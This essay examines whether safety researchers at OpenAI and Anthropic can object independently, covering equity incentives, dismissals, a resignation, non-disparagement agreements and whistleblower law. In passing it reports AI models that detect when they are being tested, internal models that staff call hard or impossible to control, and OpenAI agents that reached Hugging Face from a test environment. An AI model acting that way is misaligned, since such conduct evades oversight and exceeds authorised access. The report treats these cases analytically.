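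Some signers were blunter in their personal comments than in the statement. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, described a "deadly race" that nobody would leave on their own. His colleague Micah Carroll, who works on preparing for misaligned models, feared that efforts to reduce the risks would not keep up with new releases. John Schulman, by then at the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted companies not to wait for the government before they began designing ways to slow down. These comments are some evidence against cognitive capture, because people who had fully adopted a reassuring company outlook would not write them.

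The petition is a weaker test of independence than it may appear from its list of names, though. A signer risks very little by asking for tools that might later slow every company, far less than she would by asking her own company to hold back the model it hopes to launch next month. The argument that nobody can slow down alone may be correct, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to keep going. A safety researcher could sincerely sign the petition in July and then approve a risky release in August because the tools did not exist yet.

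#### What staff pressure changed

*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that employees influenced OpenAI's policies that year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Staff also told Curi they had helped push the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California. At Anthropic, researchers complicated the company's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

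People who say they changed a company's policy may overrate their own part in it, but in this case a source with the opposite interest agreed with them. The source, who was close to the Trump administration, complained to Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI. The company's spokesperson welcomed internal debate but said that the progress of its own technology drove its positions. Curi also notes that executives were adapting to a public backlash and a run of safety incidents, so they might have changed their positions anyway.

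The influence also depended on who was asking. The best machine learning researchers are so scarce that some have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, with favourable vesting schedules. Dismissing one of them would hurt the company badly, so q in the formula is close to zero for them. An analyst who runs safety tests can't assume the same, because a few hundred other people could do the job.

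### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Unlike the petition's signers, who kept their jobs and their stock, Jacob Coxon gave up both when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He had been there four months and left because he was afraid of where AI was heading.

Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that Anthropic required employees to stay for six months before any of their stock vested. He left two months short of that. If his grant vested evenly over four years, as is common, staying those two months would have earned him an eighth of it shortly before the company listed on the stock exchange. Nobody has published the size of the grant, so the sum he gave up is unknown.

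Coxon said this made him more credible, because he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That answers people who called his warning a marketing stunt, a common suspicion when AI staff describe their own products as deadly. However, he still held OpenAI stock, which might gain value if his warnings hurt only Anthropic, but would probably lose value if they led to tighter rules for the whole industry. His stake gives sceptics no clear reason to discount what he said, though it may have helped him afford to resign.

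Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. He told Mills he was worried about what would come next, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip steps in its oversight. He also pointed to models that can detect when someone is testing them, which he described as a daily fact of the work. His resignation is therefore good evidence that an insider was frightened and gave something up to act on that fear, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic had broken its own rules.

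Several colleagues who still worked at Anthropic publicly endorsed Coxon's concerns, according to Curi, which was unusual. One of them, head of alignment science Evan Hubinger, agreed that the company had no plan yet. These colleagues also owned stock, in many cases far more than Coxon did. They could still say openly that the danger was real, at least after a colleague had said so to an audience of many millions.

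Coxon's departure after four months fits both a social and a financial explanation. He had fewer friends in the company to disappoint and had spent less time absorbing its outlook. He had also built up less equity than a colleague of three years, so leaving cost him less. Mills notes that other researchers, particularly at Google, had resigned over safety after years of work, presumably once their stock had vested. Employees who have just joined or whose stock has just vested can leave more easily than those halfway through a large grant. If that pattern holds more widely, people midway through a grant would rarely resign over safety, but two kinds of example are far too few to establish it.

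### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Coxon chose to leave. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety and wanted to stay.

Korbak and Balesni had both worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had let two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records about it, and Korbak was METR's technical point of contact. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, published a detailed report in late August. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She had also coined the term "pacing", which the July petition made popular.

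#### OpenAI's account

When the Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, the company said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures and broken the trust its work depends on. A week later, after the researchers had published their letter, OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies". It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", in a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

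OpenAI said in a statement to NPR that the three had each broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It also shared a memo in which a research leader told staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," and strongly agreed with the recommendations the three had made. The company said it still intended to bring in outside evaluators.

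It did not say publicly what the violations were. It may have had good reasons, because describing the violations could reveal the information it wanted to protect, and employers rarely discuss individual dismissals in detail. But without those details, outsiders cannot check the claim.

#### The researchers' account

Korbak said the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said the only reason he heard was the way he had communicated with METR, and that nobody gave him an example or put anything in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

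Balesni said the company accused him in his exit call of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. He had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning that people can follow their written reasoning and catch signs of bad behaviour. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

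Wang was told the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and she asked the IT department to end it when she no longer needed it, but it didn't. The executive's messages arrived mixed in with her own, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes.

All three denied being the source for an article in The Information on 1 September about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra models that might make the models harder to monitor. They said the article had undermined their work. They had also heard rumours about a board-level memo that somebody had shared, but OpenAI had never raised it with them.

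#### Can both accounts be true?

Neither side disputes that Korbak communicated closely with METR, that Balesni shared documents outside the company, or that Wang opened an email that wasn't meant for her. They disagree about whether the company had authorised this conduct, how serious it was, and why the company acted when it did.

The three wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation during the investigation itself. If so, an honest employee could have broken a rule that she reasonably read another way. An honest manager could also have concluded that someone handling secrets about an unprecedented incident had been careless. But a company can also have a genuine rule and enforce it mainly against people who annoy it. The most telling evidence would be how OpenAI treated other employees who handled information in the same way but did not press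 for outside scrutiny, and OpenAI has published nothing about that.

OpenAI had been through a similar dispute before. In 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said that the company had officially warned him for sending the board a memo about weak security. He also said that before firing him, it questioned him about the superalignment team's loyalty, his views on safety and his actions during the 2023 board crisis. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, took this as a sign that OpenAI treated any concern as a threat. OpenAI said at the time that Aschenbrenner's concerns had not led to his departure. The resemblance should make an outsider somewhat more suspicious of the later dismissals, but it can't settle what happened in either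 case, because both are disputed.

#### The effect on colleagues

OpenAI's remaining safety staff had to decide what they could still do without risking dismissal, whatever the company intended. The three wrote that if normal conduct in September was grounds for dismissal in October, everyone had to guess what was allowed. Wang told colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be dismissed next.

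In the cost formula, this kind of uncertainty raises the expected cost of objecting. The researcher described earlier has $4 million of unvested equity. If the dismissals raise her estimated chance of being fired for an objection from 2% to 5%, her expected loss from dismissal rises from $80,000 to $200,000. She might respond by avoiding METR's calls while continuing to raise concerns with her managers. That would protect her job, but it would also cut off the people best placed to notice a mistake she shared with her managers.

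The three sounded loyal to OpenAI. They called themselves immensely proud to have worked there, and closed by writing that OpenAI is nothing without its people, a sentence hundreds of staff had posted in November 2023 when they wanted Altman back. They sent their letter to the company's safety committees before publishing it, and asked OpenAI to set out in writing how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Their loyalty may have been part of the reason they objected, as Hirschman would have expected.

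Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats asked Altman at the end of October to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers. Such a request puts pressure on a company but doesn't give its employees legal protection.

### Doubts about unreleased models

The next objection was anonymous. On 24 November, five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates spoke to the reporter, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Some said the models were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests.

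According to Faisal's (2026) summary of the report in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models*, staff were debating whether the companies should keep such models for internal use, sell narrower products with limited outside access, or stop training more powerful ones. Any of these options would cost shareholders money. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others thought training should stop.

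Neither company dismissed the concern. OpenAI told Axios its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but added that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. This is a fair point against the first option, since OpenAI's agents had reached Hugging Face from a test rather than a product.

Of the five episodes, this one comes closest to the decision at issue, whether to withhold a valuable model. Anthropic's staff still could not sell most of their stock at the time, and news that the company's best models might never go on sale could have reduced its value. The shares fell to their lowest point that week, but nothing shows that the report was the cause, and they had recovered by the following Monday.

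There were fewer sources than the headline suggests. Two dozen people would be about half a percent of Anthropic's staff, even if all of them had worked there. "Many" is the sources' estimate of what colleagues think, and people who talk to reporters about a danger may know more colleagues who share their fear than other employees do. It is also unclear from the published accounts how many of the sources were safety staff, how much stock they held, or whether they had told their managers the same thing. Speaking anonymously kept their risk of dismissal low, though not zero at a company that investigates leaks.

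### The objections nobody sees

Counting these episodes can't show whether insiders object often or rarely. That would require knowing how many times staff objected and how many times they had good reason to, and outsiders know neither number.

Two hypothetical companies each make 100 decisions that deserve an objection. Safety staff at the first nearly always object and managers nearly always listen, while staff at the second rarely object.

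| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that deserve an objection | 100 | 100 |
| Staff object in private | 80 | 10 |
| Managers change the plan | 78 | 8 |
| Managers refuse, and the objector goes public | 2 | 2 |
| Staff stay silent | 20 | 90 |

Company A's staff objected eight times as often as the other company's, but a newspaper reader would learn of two angry objectors at each company and might think the companies equally bad. If Company A's managers had listened two more times, it would have had no public cases, just like a company whose staff never object.

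When an employee objects privately and succeeds, there is often little public evidence of it. An employee may have fought for the training delay that Anthropic disclosed to investors, or everyone may have agreed from the start. Doubts that employees keep to themselves can stay hidden even longer. Ivan Vendrov published an essay about his doubts over Anthropic's alignment research almost four years later, and most people who keep quiet about a doubt never write one.

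A general claim is easier to test than a rate because one clear exception refutes it. Equity does not always silence people. Coxon gave up his, Hubinger publicly agreed with him while still employed, and several of Anthropic's founders signed a petition for tools that could one day slow the AI development behind their wealth. Working at an AI company for years does not seem to always wear away a person's fear of AI either, since Hubinger and many of the petition's signers had done so.

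Equity might still make objections rarer, or steer staff towards objections that put less of their money at risk. The numbers are consistent with this. More than 700 people at OpenAI signed a letter that protected their shares, 394 signed a petition that did them no obvious harm, about two dozen people at or close to two companies spoke anonymously about models that should stay unreleased, and one person is known to have left two months before his stock vested. But the four groups faced different questions, and perhaps far fewer people agreed with Coxon than with the petition. We would expect fewer people to object as the potential financial loss rises if money mattered, or if the more drastic views were less common.

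None of the five episodes involves a named safety employee with a large unvested stake who publicly opposed a particular model's release before the company had decided. That would be the hardest test of independence. Perhaps nobody has dared, or managers gave way in private each time. Confidentiality agreements may also explain the absence, because an employee who publicly describes an unreleased model's test results has almost certainly broken hers.

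## What did non-disparagement agreements do, and what restricts speech now?

A confidentiality agreement lets a former employee criticise the company using public information. Until May 2024, many people who had left OpenAI could not safely do even that, because they had promised never to criticise the company or mention that they had made the promise.

Whistleblower Network News quotes Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who revealed OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, on how much it covered. A former employee might have broken it by telling a friend that OpenAI's latest public research paper was low-quality. An ordinary confidentiality agreement would have allowed that remark.

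| What a former employee wants to say | Ordinary confidentiality agreement | OpenAI's exit agreement before May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| "Its published safety paper is weak." | Allowed | Forbidden |
| "It skipped a test last spring," which only insiders know | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| "I promised not to criticise it." | Usually allowed | Forbidden |
| "I think it misled investors," to a federal regulator | Protected by law | Protected by law, though the text reportedly made no exception |

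### What OpenAI's staff signed, and when

OpenAI paid its staff in units, its own form of equity. Under the documents governing these units, departing employees would lose even their vested units unless they signed a general release within 60 days. Employers often ask for a general release, which is usually a promise not to sue over anything that happened during the job. A recruit who noticed the condition probably expected the release to contain nothing more restrictive than that.

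The document OpenAI gave her when she left went much further. She had to promise not to make derogatory statements "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", and to keep the terms confidential "now and forever". If she broke these promises, she would owe OpenAI for any damage it suffered, without limit. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the online forum LessWrong, quotes these clauses and estimates that more than 500 people may have signed.

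In two cases that Piper documented, the exit papers gave departing employees only seven days to sign, although the equity papers allowed 60. When one employee asked for another week to review the exit papers, an OpenAI representative replied that the company required a signature within seven days. Another employee asked for two more weeks and was warned that not signing could affect their equity.

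Most people gave in, according to Piper. When one former employee refused and looked for a lawyer, OpenAI stopped warning that it could cancel his units and instead wrote that he would be ineligible for future tender offers. He would have remained wealthy on paper, but with no date by which he could expect to sell his units.

The equity papers also gave OpenAI sole discretion to choose who could take part in share sales and to reduce a dismissed employee's vested holding to zero. At an ordinary company, the researcher described earlier would risk only her $4 million of unvested equity if an objection got her dismissed. Under OpenAI's terms she would have risked her whole $10 million, so a 2% chance of dismissal would have cost her $200,000 on average instead of $80,000. But many current employees seem to have learned of these terms only when Piper published them, and the terms could not have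 deterred anyone who didn't know about them.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who left in April 2024, did not sign the non-disparagement agreement. He wrote online soon afterwards that the equity he was giving up would have made up about 85% of his family's wealth. He wanted to stay free to criticise OpenAI later, although he didn't yet know what he would say and was a little scared of media attention. The confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still applied.

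One reader wondered whether Kokotajlo could have done more good by signing the non-disparagement agreement and giving the money away. Another thought that anyone who has signed such an agreement with a leading AI company should probably not lead work on AI safety or policy. Kokotajlo had a decent chance of doing that work, so this reader thought his freedom was worth more than the donation. Kokotajlo wasn't sure the sacrifice had been worth it.

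OpenAI said a few weeks later that it would not cancel anyone's vested units, whether or not they had signed. He presumably kept his, though he could not have known he would when he refused to sign.

### What did OpenAI's leaders know?

Piper published her first article on 17 May 2024. In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), she wrote that employees who refused to sign the agreement, or later broke it, could lose vested equity probably worth millions of dollars.

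Sam Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He wrote that the provision should never have been in the company's documents, that it was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running OpenAI, and that he had not known about it but should have. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes this part of his statement.

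Piper then published the documents themselves. On 10 April 2023, Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that handled the equity, and he was the only person who signed them. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, the vice president of people, had signed a separation letter that plainly required the recipient to sign a release within 60 days to keep vested units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement.

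Altman's signature shows that he approved the terms, but he could have missed a few clauses about departing staff, since chief executives sign long documents that lawyers have drafted. Kwon's letter is harder to explain as an oversight, because the threat was in plain language. Kwon told employees that the provision dated from 2019, that his team had caught it about a month earlier, and that he was to blame for the delay.

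In a declaration filed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov accused Altman of having "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew, according to Fortune (2025). Markov had by then moved to Anthropic, a competitor. He may still be right, but the published documents don't establish what Altman had read or remembered.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that on 23 May OpenAI began releasing most of its former employees from their non-disparagement clauses. OpenAI also said it would remove the clause from its standard exit papers. In some messages, it told people only that it did not intend to enforce the agreement, which is weaker than a release because OpenAI could later decide to enforce it.

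Other messages lifted the ban on criticism without mentioning the secrecy term. One recipient wanted to announce that the ban had been lifted, but realised this would reveal the agreement they had promised to keep secret. They wrote to OpenAI's human resources department for permission and got it.

### Anthropic's severance agreements

In the summer of 2024, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic had also asked at least one employee to sign a secret non-disparagement agreement in exchange for a significant sum. He relied on private information that he said he couldn't share. He said he didn't know of Anthropic withholding vested equity or doing anything similar.

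Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had never tied non-disparagement agreements to vested equity, but had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that this conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June. Anyone who had signed them could now say so, and Anthropic would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

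McCandlish also expressed regret that some of the old agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could disclose them. Habryka called this false, and a former employee confirmed that their own agreement had explicitly forbidden them to mention it, though they thought McCandlish might not have known. Anthropic then clarified that it did not deny having offered secret agreements, and released that former employee from theirs entirely.

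The two companies' agreements put very different amounts of money at stake. A departing employee who turned down Anthropic's severance offer lost pay she had not yet earned, while one who refused to sign OpenAI's papers risked losing stock that was supposed to be hers already. Severance usually goes to people a company dismisses or lays off. A researcher who left Anthropic in June 2023 said the company had never offered one of these agreements.

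A start-up founder in the discussion defended the clauses as legal boilerplate. An investor and a law firm had given the founder's company severance templates that contained both a ban on disparagement and a confidentiality term. The founder argued that dismissed employees sometimes tell a one-sided story that an employer can't answer without exposing private details about other people, and that keeping severance terms secret stops the next person from demanding the same amount.

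These are reasonable grounds for keeping the size of a payment confidential, but much weaker grounds for hiding a person's promise not to criticise an AI company, because listeners will then mistake that person's silence for approval. Habryka thought the secrecy caused much of the harm at both companies.

### When does such a promise bind?

A contract normally needs each side to give the other something, which lawyers call consideration. Severance pay that the company doesn't already owe usually counts, but letting someone keep property she already owns usually doesn't. OpenAI might have argued that its units had come with a condition from the start, so nobody fully owned them before signing a release. A former employee could have answered that she had agreed only to give up lawsuits, and that a lifelong ban on criticism was a new demand.

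That argument would have been strong, and courts can also refuse to enforce terms that are grossly unfair or against public policy. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Piper that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who headed research at the evaluation group METR, had signed the agreement and later received legal advice that all of it was probably unenforceable.

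#### The SEC's rule

The law protects some speech even if a contract forbids it. Under Rule 21F-17(a) of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, nobody may impede a person from reporting a possible securities violation to SEC staff. Threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement over such a report breaks the rule.

In July 2024, lawyers for one or more OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate the company's agreements. They alleged that the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, that employees needed OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and that OpenAI made staff waive the rewards Congress offers whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley said the policies appeared to have a "chilling effect" (ABC News, *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure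 agreements with employees*). In a letter to Altman that August, Grassley (2024) worried that the agreements might be stopping employees from talking to regulators.

A complaint is only an allegation, but the SEC had acted against companies over similar terms before. In January 2024 it made J.P. Morgan pay $18 million over confidentiality terms in agreements with clients. In its first such case, in 2015, it sanctioned the engineering company KBR even though KBR had agreed to fix its wording and contact the employees who had signed.

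The rule has a narrow purpose, however. It would protect an OpenAI employee who told the SEC that the company had lied to investors about a model's safety, but not if she told a newspaper that the model was dangerous.

#### California and the labour board

OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so California's rules matter to most of their staff. Since 2022, California employers may not use a separation agreement to stop a departing employee from disclosing workplace conduct that she reasonably believes is unlawful. They must also tell her that she can consult a lawyer and give her at least five business days to do so.

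OpenAI's seven-day deadline would usually have included five business days, so the haste Piper described may have been legal. The protection for talking about unlawful conduct also does little to help safety staff. Releasing a model that a careful person would hold back can be a terrible decision without breaking any law, and an employee who isn't sure whether a release is illegal can't be sure that she may talk about it.

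In February 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency, ruled against McLaren Macomb, a Michigan hospital that had offered furloughed workers severance pay if they kept the terms secret and did not disparage the hospital. The board held that even offering such broad terms violated American labour law, because workers have a right to discuss their conditions of employment.

The McLaren Macomb ruling didn't apply to supervisors, as IT Brew (2024) pointed out in its coverage of OpenAI. Supervisors are people who use their own judgment to direct, discipline or dismiss others. That probably includes the head of a safety team, so the people closest to release decisions may have the least protection. It is also unclear whether raising a worry about a model's effect on the public would count as discussing working conditions. And the board's view can change with its members, since McLaren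 Macomb itself overturned two decisions from 2020.

### Why an invalid clause can still keep people quiet

Someone who would win in court still has to pay a lawyer. Suppose a former researcher who wants to publish a critical essay thinks there is a 2% chance that the company will sue. She expects that defending herself would cost $300,000, and that she would have a 10% chance of losing and owing another $5 million. Her expected cost is 2% × ($300,000 + 10% × $5 million), or $16,000. If she were certain to win, it would still be $6,000. The essay may be worth far more than that to the public, but she pays the cost herself and gets little of the benefit.

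Control over share sales is a stronger threat because the company can use it without going to court. If she holds $3 million in stock and sees a 5% chance that the company will shut her out of every sale, her expected loss is $150,000, more than nine times the cost of the lawsuit. The expected loss would be lower if she could eventually sell some other way. Still, she would have to be the one to sue, possibly with most of her wealth in stock she can't sell.

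Secrecy made it harder for former colleagues to find out how weak the agreement was. They could not compare their papers, pool money for a lawyer, or learn that someone else had refused and suffered no penalty.

There is less evidence that the clause changed what people said than its terms would suggest. Barnes did not remember fear of a financial penalty ever affecting her decisions. When she signed, she assumed that OpenAI could not possibly sue her for saying something true and reasonable, and she thought that suing over sensible safety criticism would be against the company's interests. She still thought signing had probably had some effect, because she wanted AI companies to see her as someone who keeps agreements and can be trusted with confidential information.

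Jacob Hilton, another former OpenAI employee who had been under one of the agreements, thought some people might never have noticed the clause when they signed. Another participant in the online discussion guessed that many had forgotten it or were prepared to ignore it. Others were more careful, such as the person who asked permission before announcing that they had been released from their agreement. Such a clause probably silences the most scrupulous people first, and outsiders would have had particular reason to trust their criticism.

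### When silence becomes informative

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* proposed that former OpenAI staff who were free to criticise the company say so publicly. People under a secret agreement could not join in, and their silence would become easier to notice. The name refers to warrant canaries, statements that some internet companies used to publish saying they had never received a secret government order for customer data. A company that received an order could not announce it, but could delete the statement.

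How much anyone can infer from silence depends on how many free people speak. If b is the share of former staff who are under an agreement and s is the share of the others who announce that they are free, then the probability that a silent person is under one is

b / (b + (1 − b)(1 − s))

If a fifth of them are under an agreement, and none of those people lie about it, the results are as follows.

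| Free people who say so | Chance that a silent person is under an agreement |
|---|---|
| 1% | 20% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 71% |
| 99% | 96% |

When *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* appeared in 2024, only five of the 500 or more people who might have signed non-disparagement agreements had publicly reported that OpenAI had released them. Piper argued in the comments that this did not mean the rest were still bound. About half a dozen former employees she had spoken to before the release had all told her afterwards that they were free of the agreements, and many others had confirmed it. She thought most people just don't make public statements about such things.

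Piper knew of two groups that OpenAI's messages releasing people from non-disparagement agreements had not reliably reached. People who had signed before 2019 might have to ask for their release, though OpenAI granted it when they did. OpenAI had also made an exception for mutual agreements, in which the company had promised not to criticise the employee either. Piper understood that these covered Ilya Sutskever and probably some of Anthropic's leaders, who had left OpenAI to found Anthropic.

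The method works better in a small group where everyone expects an answer. The post named former OpenAI staff who held senior jobs in AI policy and safety testing, including at the American and British government institutes that evaluate models. Several wrote in to say they had never signed, and their names were removed from the list. If a government institute asked every evaluator for such a statement on joining, s would rise close to 100%.

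Hilton doubted that the agreements constrained people in those jobs much. Officials and evaluators already avoid disparaging particular companies because they want to look impartial, and several of the jobs require them to give up their shares. He still called OpenAI's use of the agreements highly inappropriate. Other participants answered that the public can't tell an evaluator who is being neutral from one who has promised to keep quiet. They were right, and a one-line public statement takes very little effort.

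A company might respond by making people promise to say that they are free to speak. The American government has much less power to compel speech than to forbid it, but a participant who looked into private contracts found no clear rule against such a promise. Suing a former employee for refusing to lie would probably bring the company more criticism than the employee could.

Current staff can truthfully say they are not under a non-disparagement agreement and still be asked to sign one later. An Anthropic employee reread their contract in 2024 and found no such terms. Another participant pointed out that OpenAI's staff would have said the same, because they saw the ban only when they left. A different Anthropic employee gave a more useful answer, adding that they would refuse to sign a secret agreement if the company asked.

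### What the companies' terms restrict in 2026

OpenAI no longer ties vested equity to silence, The Information reports. Anthropic has also changed its practice, and the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits it not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage employees, candidates or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. Any non-disparagement clause it does offer must not prevent them from raising those concerns or disclosing that the clause exists.

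This policy would have ruled out the secret agreements of 2024. Anthropic can still ban other criticism, and the boundary could be hard to find. A former employee who wrote that the company had tested a model carelessly would be raising a safety concern. If she wrote that its leaders had exaggerated their commitment to safety to recruit people, a lawyer might tell her that she was criticising their honesty. Anthropic can also revise the policy with its board's approval, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so a departing employee is safer if the exception for safety concerns is written into whatever she signs.

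#### Confidentiality

Barnes thought confidentiality agreements held back more safety criticism than non-disparagement clauses had. A duty of confidentiality already covers what people saw inside the company, so a non-disparagement clause further restricts only criticism based on public information.

That duty is still in force. When OpenAI (2026) published its revised policy on raising concerns in January, it distinguished raising a concern from revealing a trade secret. Its confidentiality agreements forbid current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects. In the policy itself, OpenAI tells staff that they may report concerns to regulators, law enforcement or Congress without informing the company first. This addresses one of the SEC complaint's allegations, about needing the company's consent.

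The policy does not list journalists or independent researchers among the outside authorities, and it treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. The distinction between concerns and secrets is hard to apply to safety work because the best evidence for a concern is often secret. A former researcher is free to say publicly that a model frightens her, but if her fear comes from an unpublished test result, she can't show anyone why, and sceptics may dismiss her as vague.

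Companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy, since detailed results could help a rival or teach criminals how to misuse a model. But a company that decides what counts as confidential can also use the label to hide embarrassing facts. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 were disputing what could legitimately be kept confidential, and the company decided the question itself.

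Barnes also described pressure that isn't written into any contract. A company can become less willing to collaborate with a critic, enforce its confidentiality rules more strictly against her, or make life harder for her friends who still work there. An independent evaluator who needs early access to models has to consider this even if she has never worked for the company or owned its stock. Barnes added that some reticence is more innocent, because many researchers would rather be neutral experts than campaigners.

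#### Settlements

OpenAI's 2024 promise covered its standard exit papers. It didn't rule out non-disparagement clauses negotiated with individuals, such as an executive who leaves on bad terms or a researcher who threatens to sue over her dismissal. In such cases the company may pay more, and the employee may want it to agree not to criticise her either. A mutual ban can benefit both sides, but it keeps the public from hearing what the employee would have said.

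Anthropic told former staff in 2024 that it would keep honouring mutual non-disparagement agreements. Its current policy makes no exception for such agreements, so a new settlement with a non-disparagement clause should still allow the employee to raise safety concerns and disclose the clause.

#### Permission to sell

OpenAI told Piper in 2024 that former employees had historically been eligible to sell their shares at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change. This statement did not commit the company to continuing the practice. Piper urged it to promise never to exclude anyone for criticising it or for refusing to sign a document.

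The record since then is fairly reassuring. Keegan's *OpenAI employees are cashing out their shares, dozens making $30 million each* reports that more than 600 current and former employees took part in the October 2025 sale, which was open to people who had reached a two-year mark. Leaving the company therefore did not disqualify people, but the figures don't show whether any sellers had criticised it.

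People who can't sell their equity still have reason to care what the company thinks of them. One former OpenAI researcher who had just founded a start-up told Fortune (2026) that his vested equity was a huge proportion of his net worth and that he was stressed about what would happen to it. Jacob Coxon told Mills that he still held OpenAI equity when he resigned from Anthropic. If OpenAI has kept the discretion it had in 2023, it could in principle exclude him from its next private sale.

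A stock market listing removes most of this power, because a company can't choose which holders of freely traded shares may sell them. For Anthropic's former employees, this will happen in stages as the lock-up ends, while OpenAI's former employees will have to wait until OpenAI lists.

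## Would paying safety staff differently make them more independent?

A stock market listing lets former employees sell their shares, but it does little for the independence of a safety researcher who still works at the company and whose shares could fall in value if she objects. *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* (Adam Scholl, 2024) proposed that AI companies give the people who judge risk cash rather than equity.

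Scholl's reason was that equity gives a conflict of interest to the people responsible for raising the alarm. Early debates about AI risk often concerned elaborate schemes, such as sealing a system off so that it could only answer questions. He thought paying evaluators in shares was a far more basic failure, and one companies could easily avoid.

### How much of the pressure would cash remove?

The researcher in the earlier example has $10 million of equity, of which $4 million has not vested. If she objects, she expects to lose $50,000 through a lower share price and $80,000 through the risk of dismissal. Paying her in cash instead of equity would remove the $50,000 loss. It would not automatically remove the $80,000 loss, because she would also stop earning cash if she were dismissed.

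Paying a safety employee in cash instead of equity would probably reduce how much she loses if she is dismissed. Suppose her equity came from a single four-year grant and is worth $2.5 million a year, largely because the shares have risen since she joined. A new employer would rarely match that. Cash pay doesn't rise with the share price, so another company might offer her about the same. If she were paid $2.5 million a year in cash and could replace it within six months, being dismissed would cost her $1.25 million instead of $4 million.

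| How the company pays her | Share price | Dismissal | Expected cost of objecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary equity | $50,000 | $80,000 | $130,000 |
| Equity, but she has sold everything that vested | $20,000 | $80,000 | $100,000 |
| Cash, no comparable job elsewhere | $0 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Equity that keeps vesting after dismissal | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Cash, comparable job within six months | $0 | $25,000 | $25,000 |

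Paying a head of safety in cash instead of equity does much more for their independence than protecting them from dismissal would, because their advice often determines what the company decides. A junior tester's advice rarely does, so they should want protection from dismissal more than cash pay.

### Would anyone believe an evaluator with nothing to lose?

One participant in the discussion of Scholl's proposal, who had suggested a similar idea to various people, said the best objection they had heard was that a warning is more convincing when it costs the speaker money.

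Paying evaluators in cash instead of equity could lead them to catch more dangerous models but also raise more false alarms. As an invented example, suppose a company tests 200 models and 20 of them are dangerous. Evaluators with equity warn about 12 of the dangerous models and raise 9 false alarms. Evaluators paid in cash speak up more readily, so they warn about 16 dangerous models and raise 18 false alarms. Warnings from the first group are right 57% of the time, compared with 47% for the second, so managers have some reason to take them more seriously. But the first group misses eight dangerous models, twice as many as the second.

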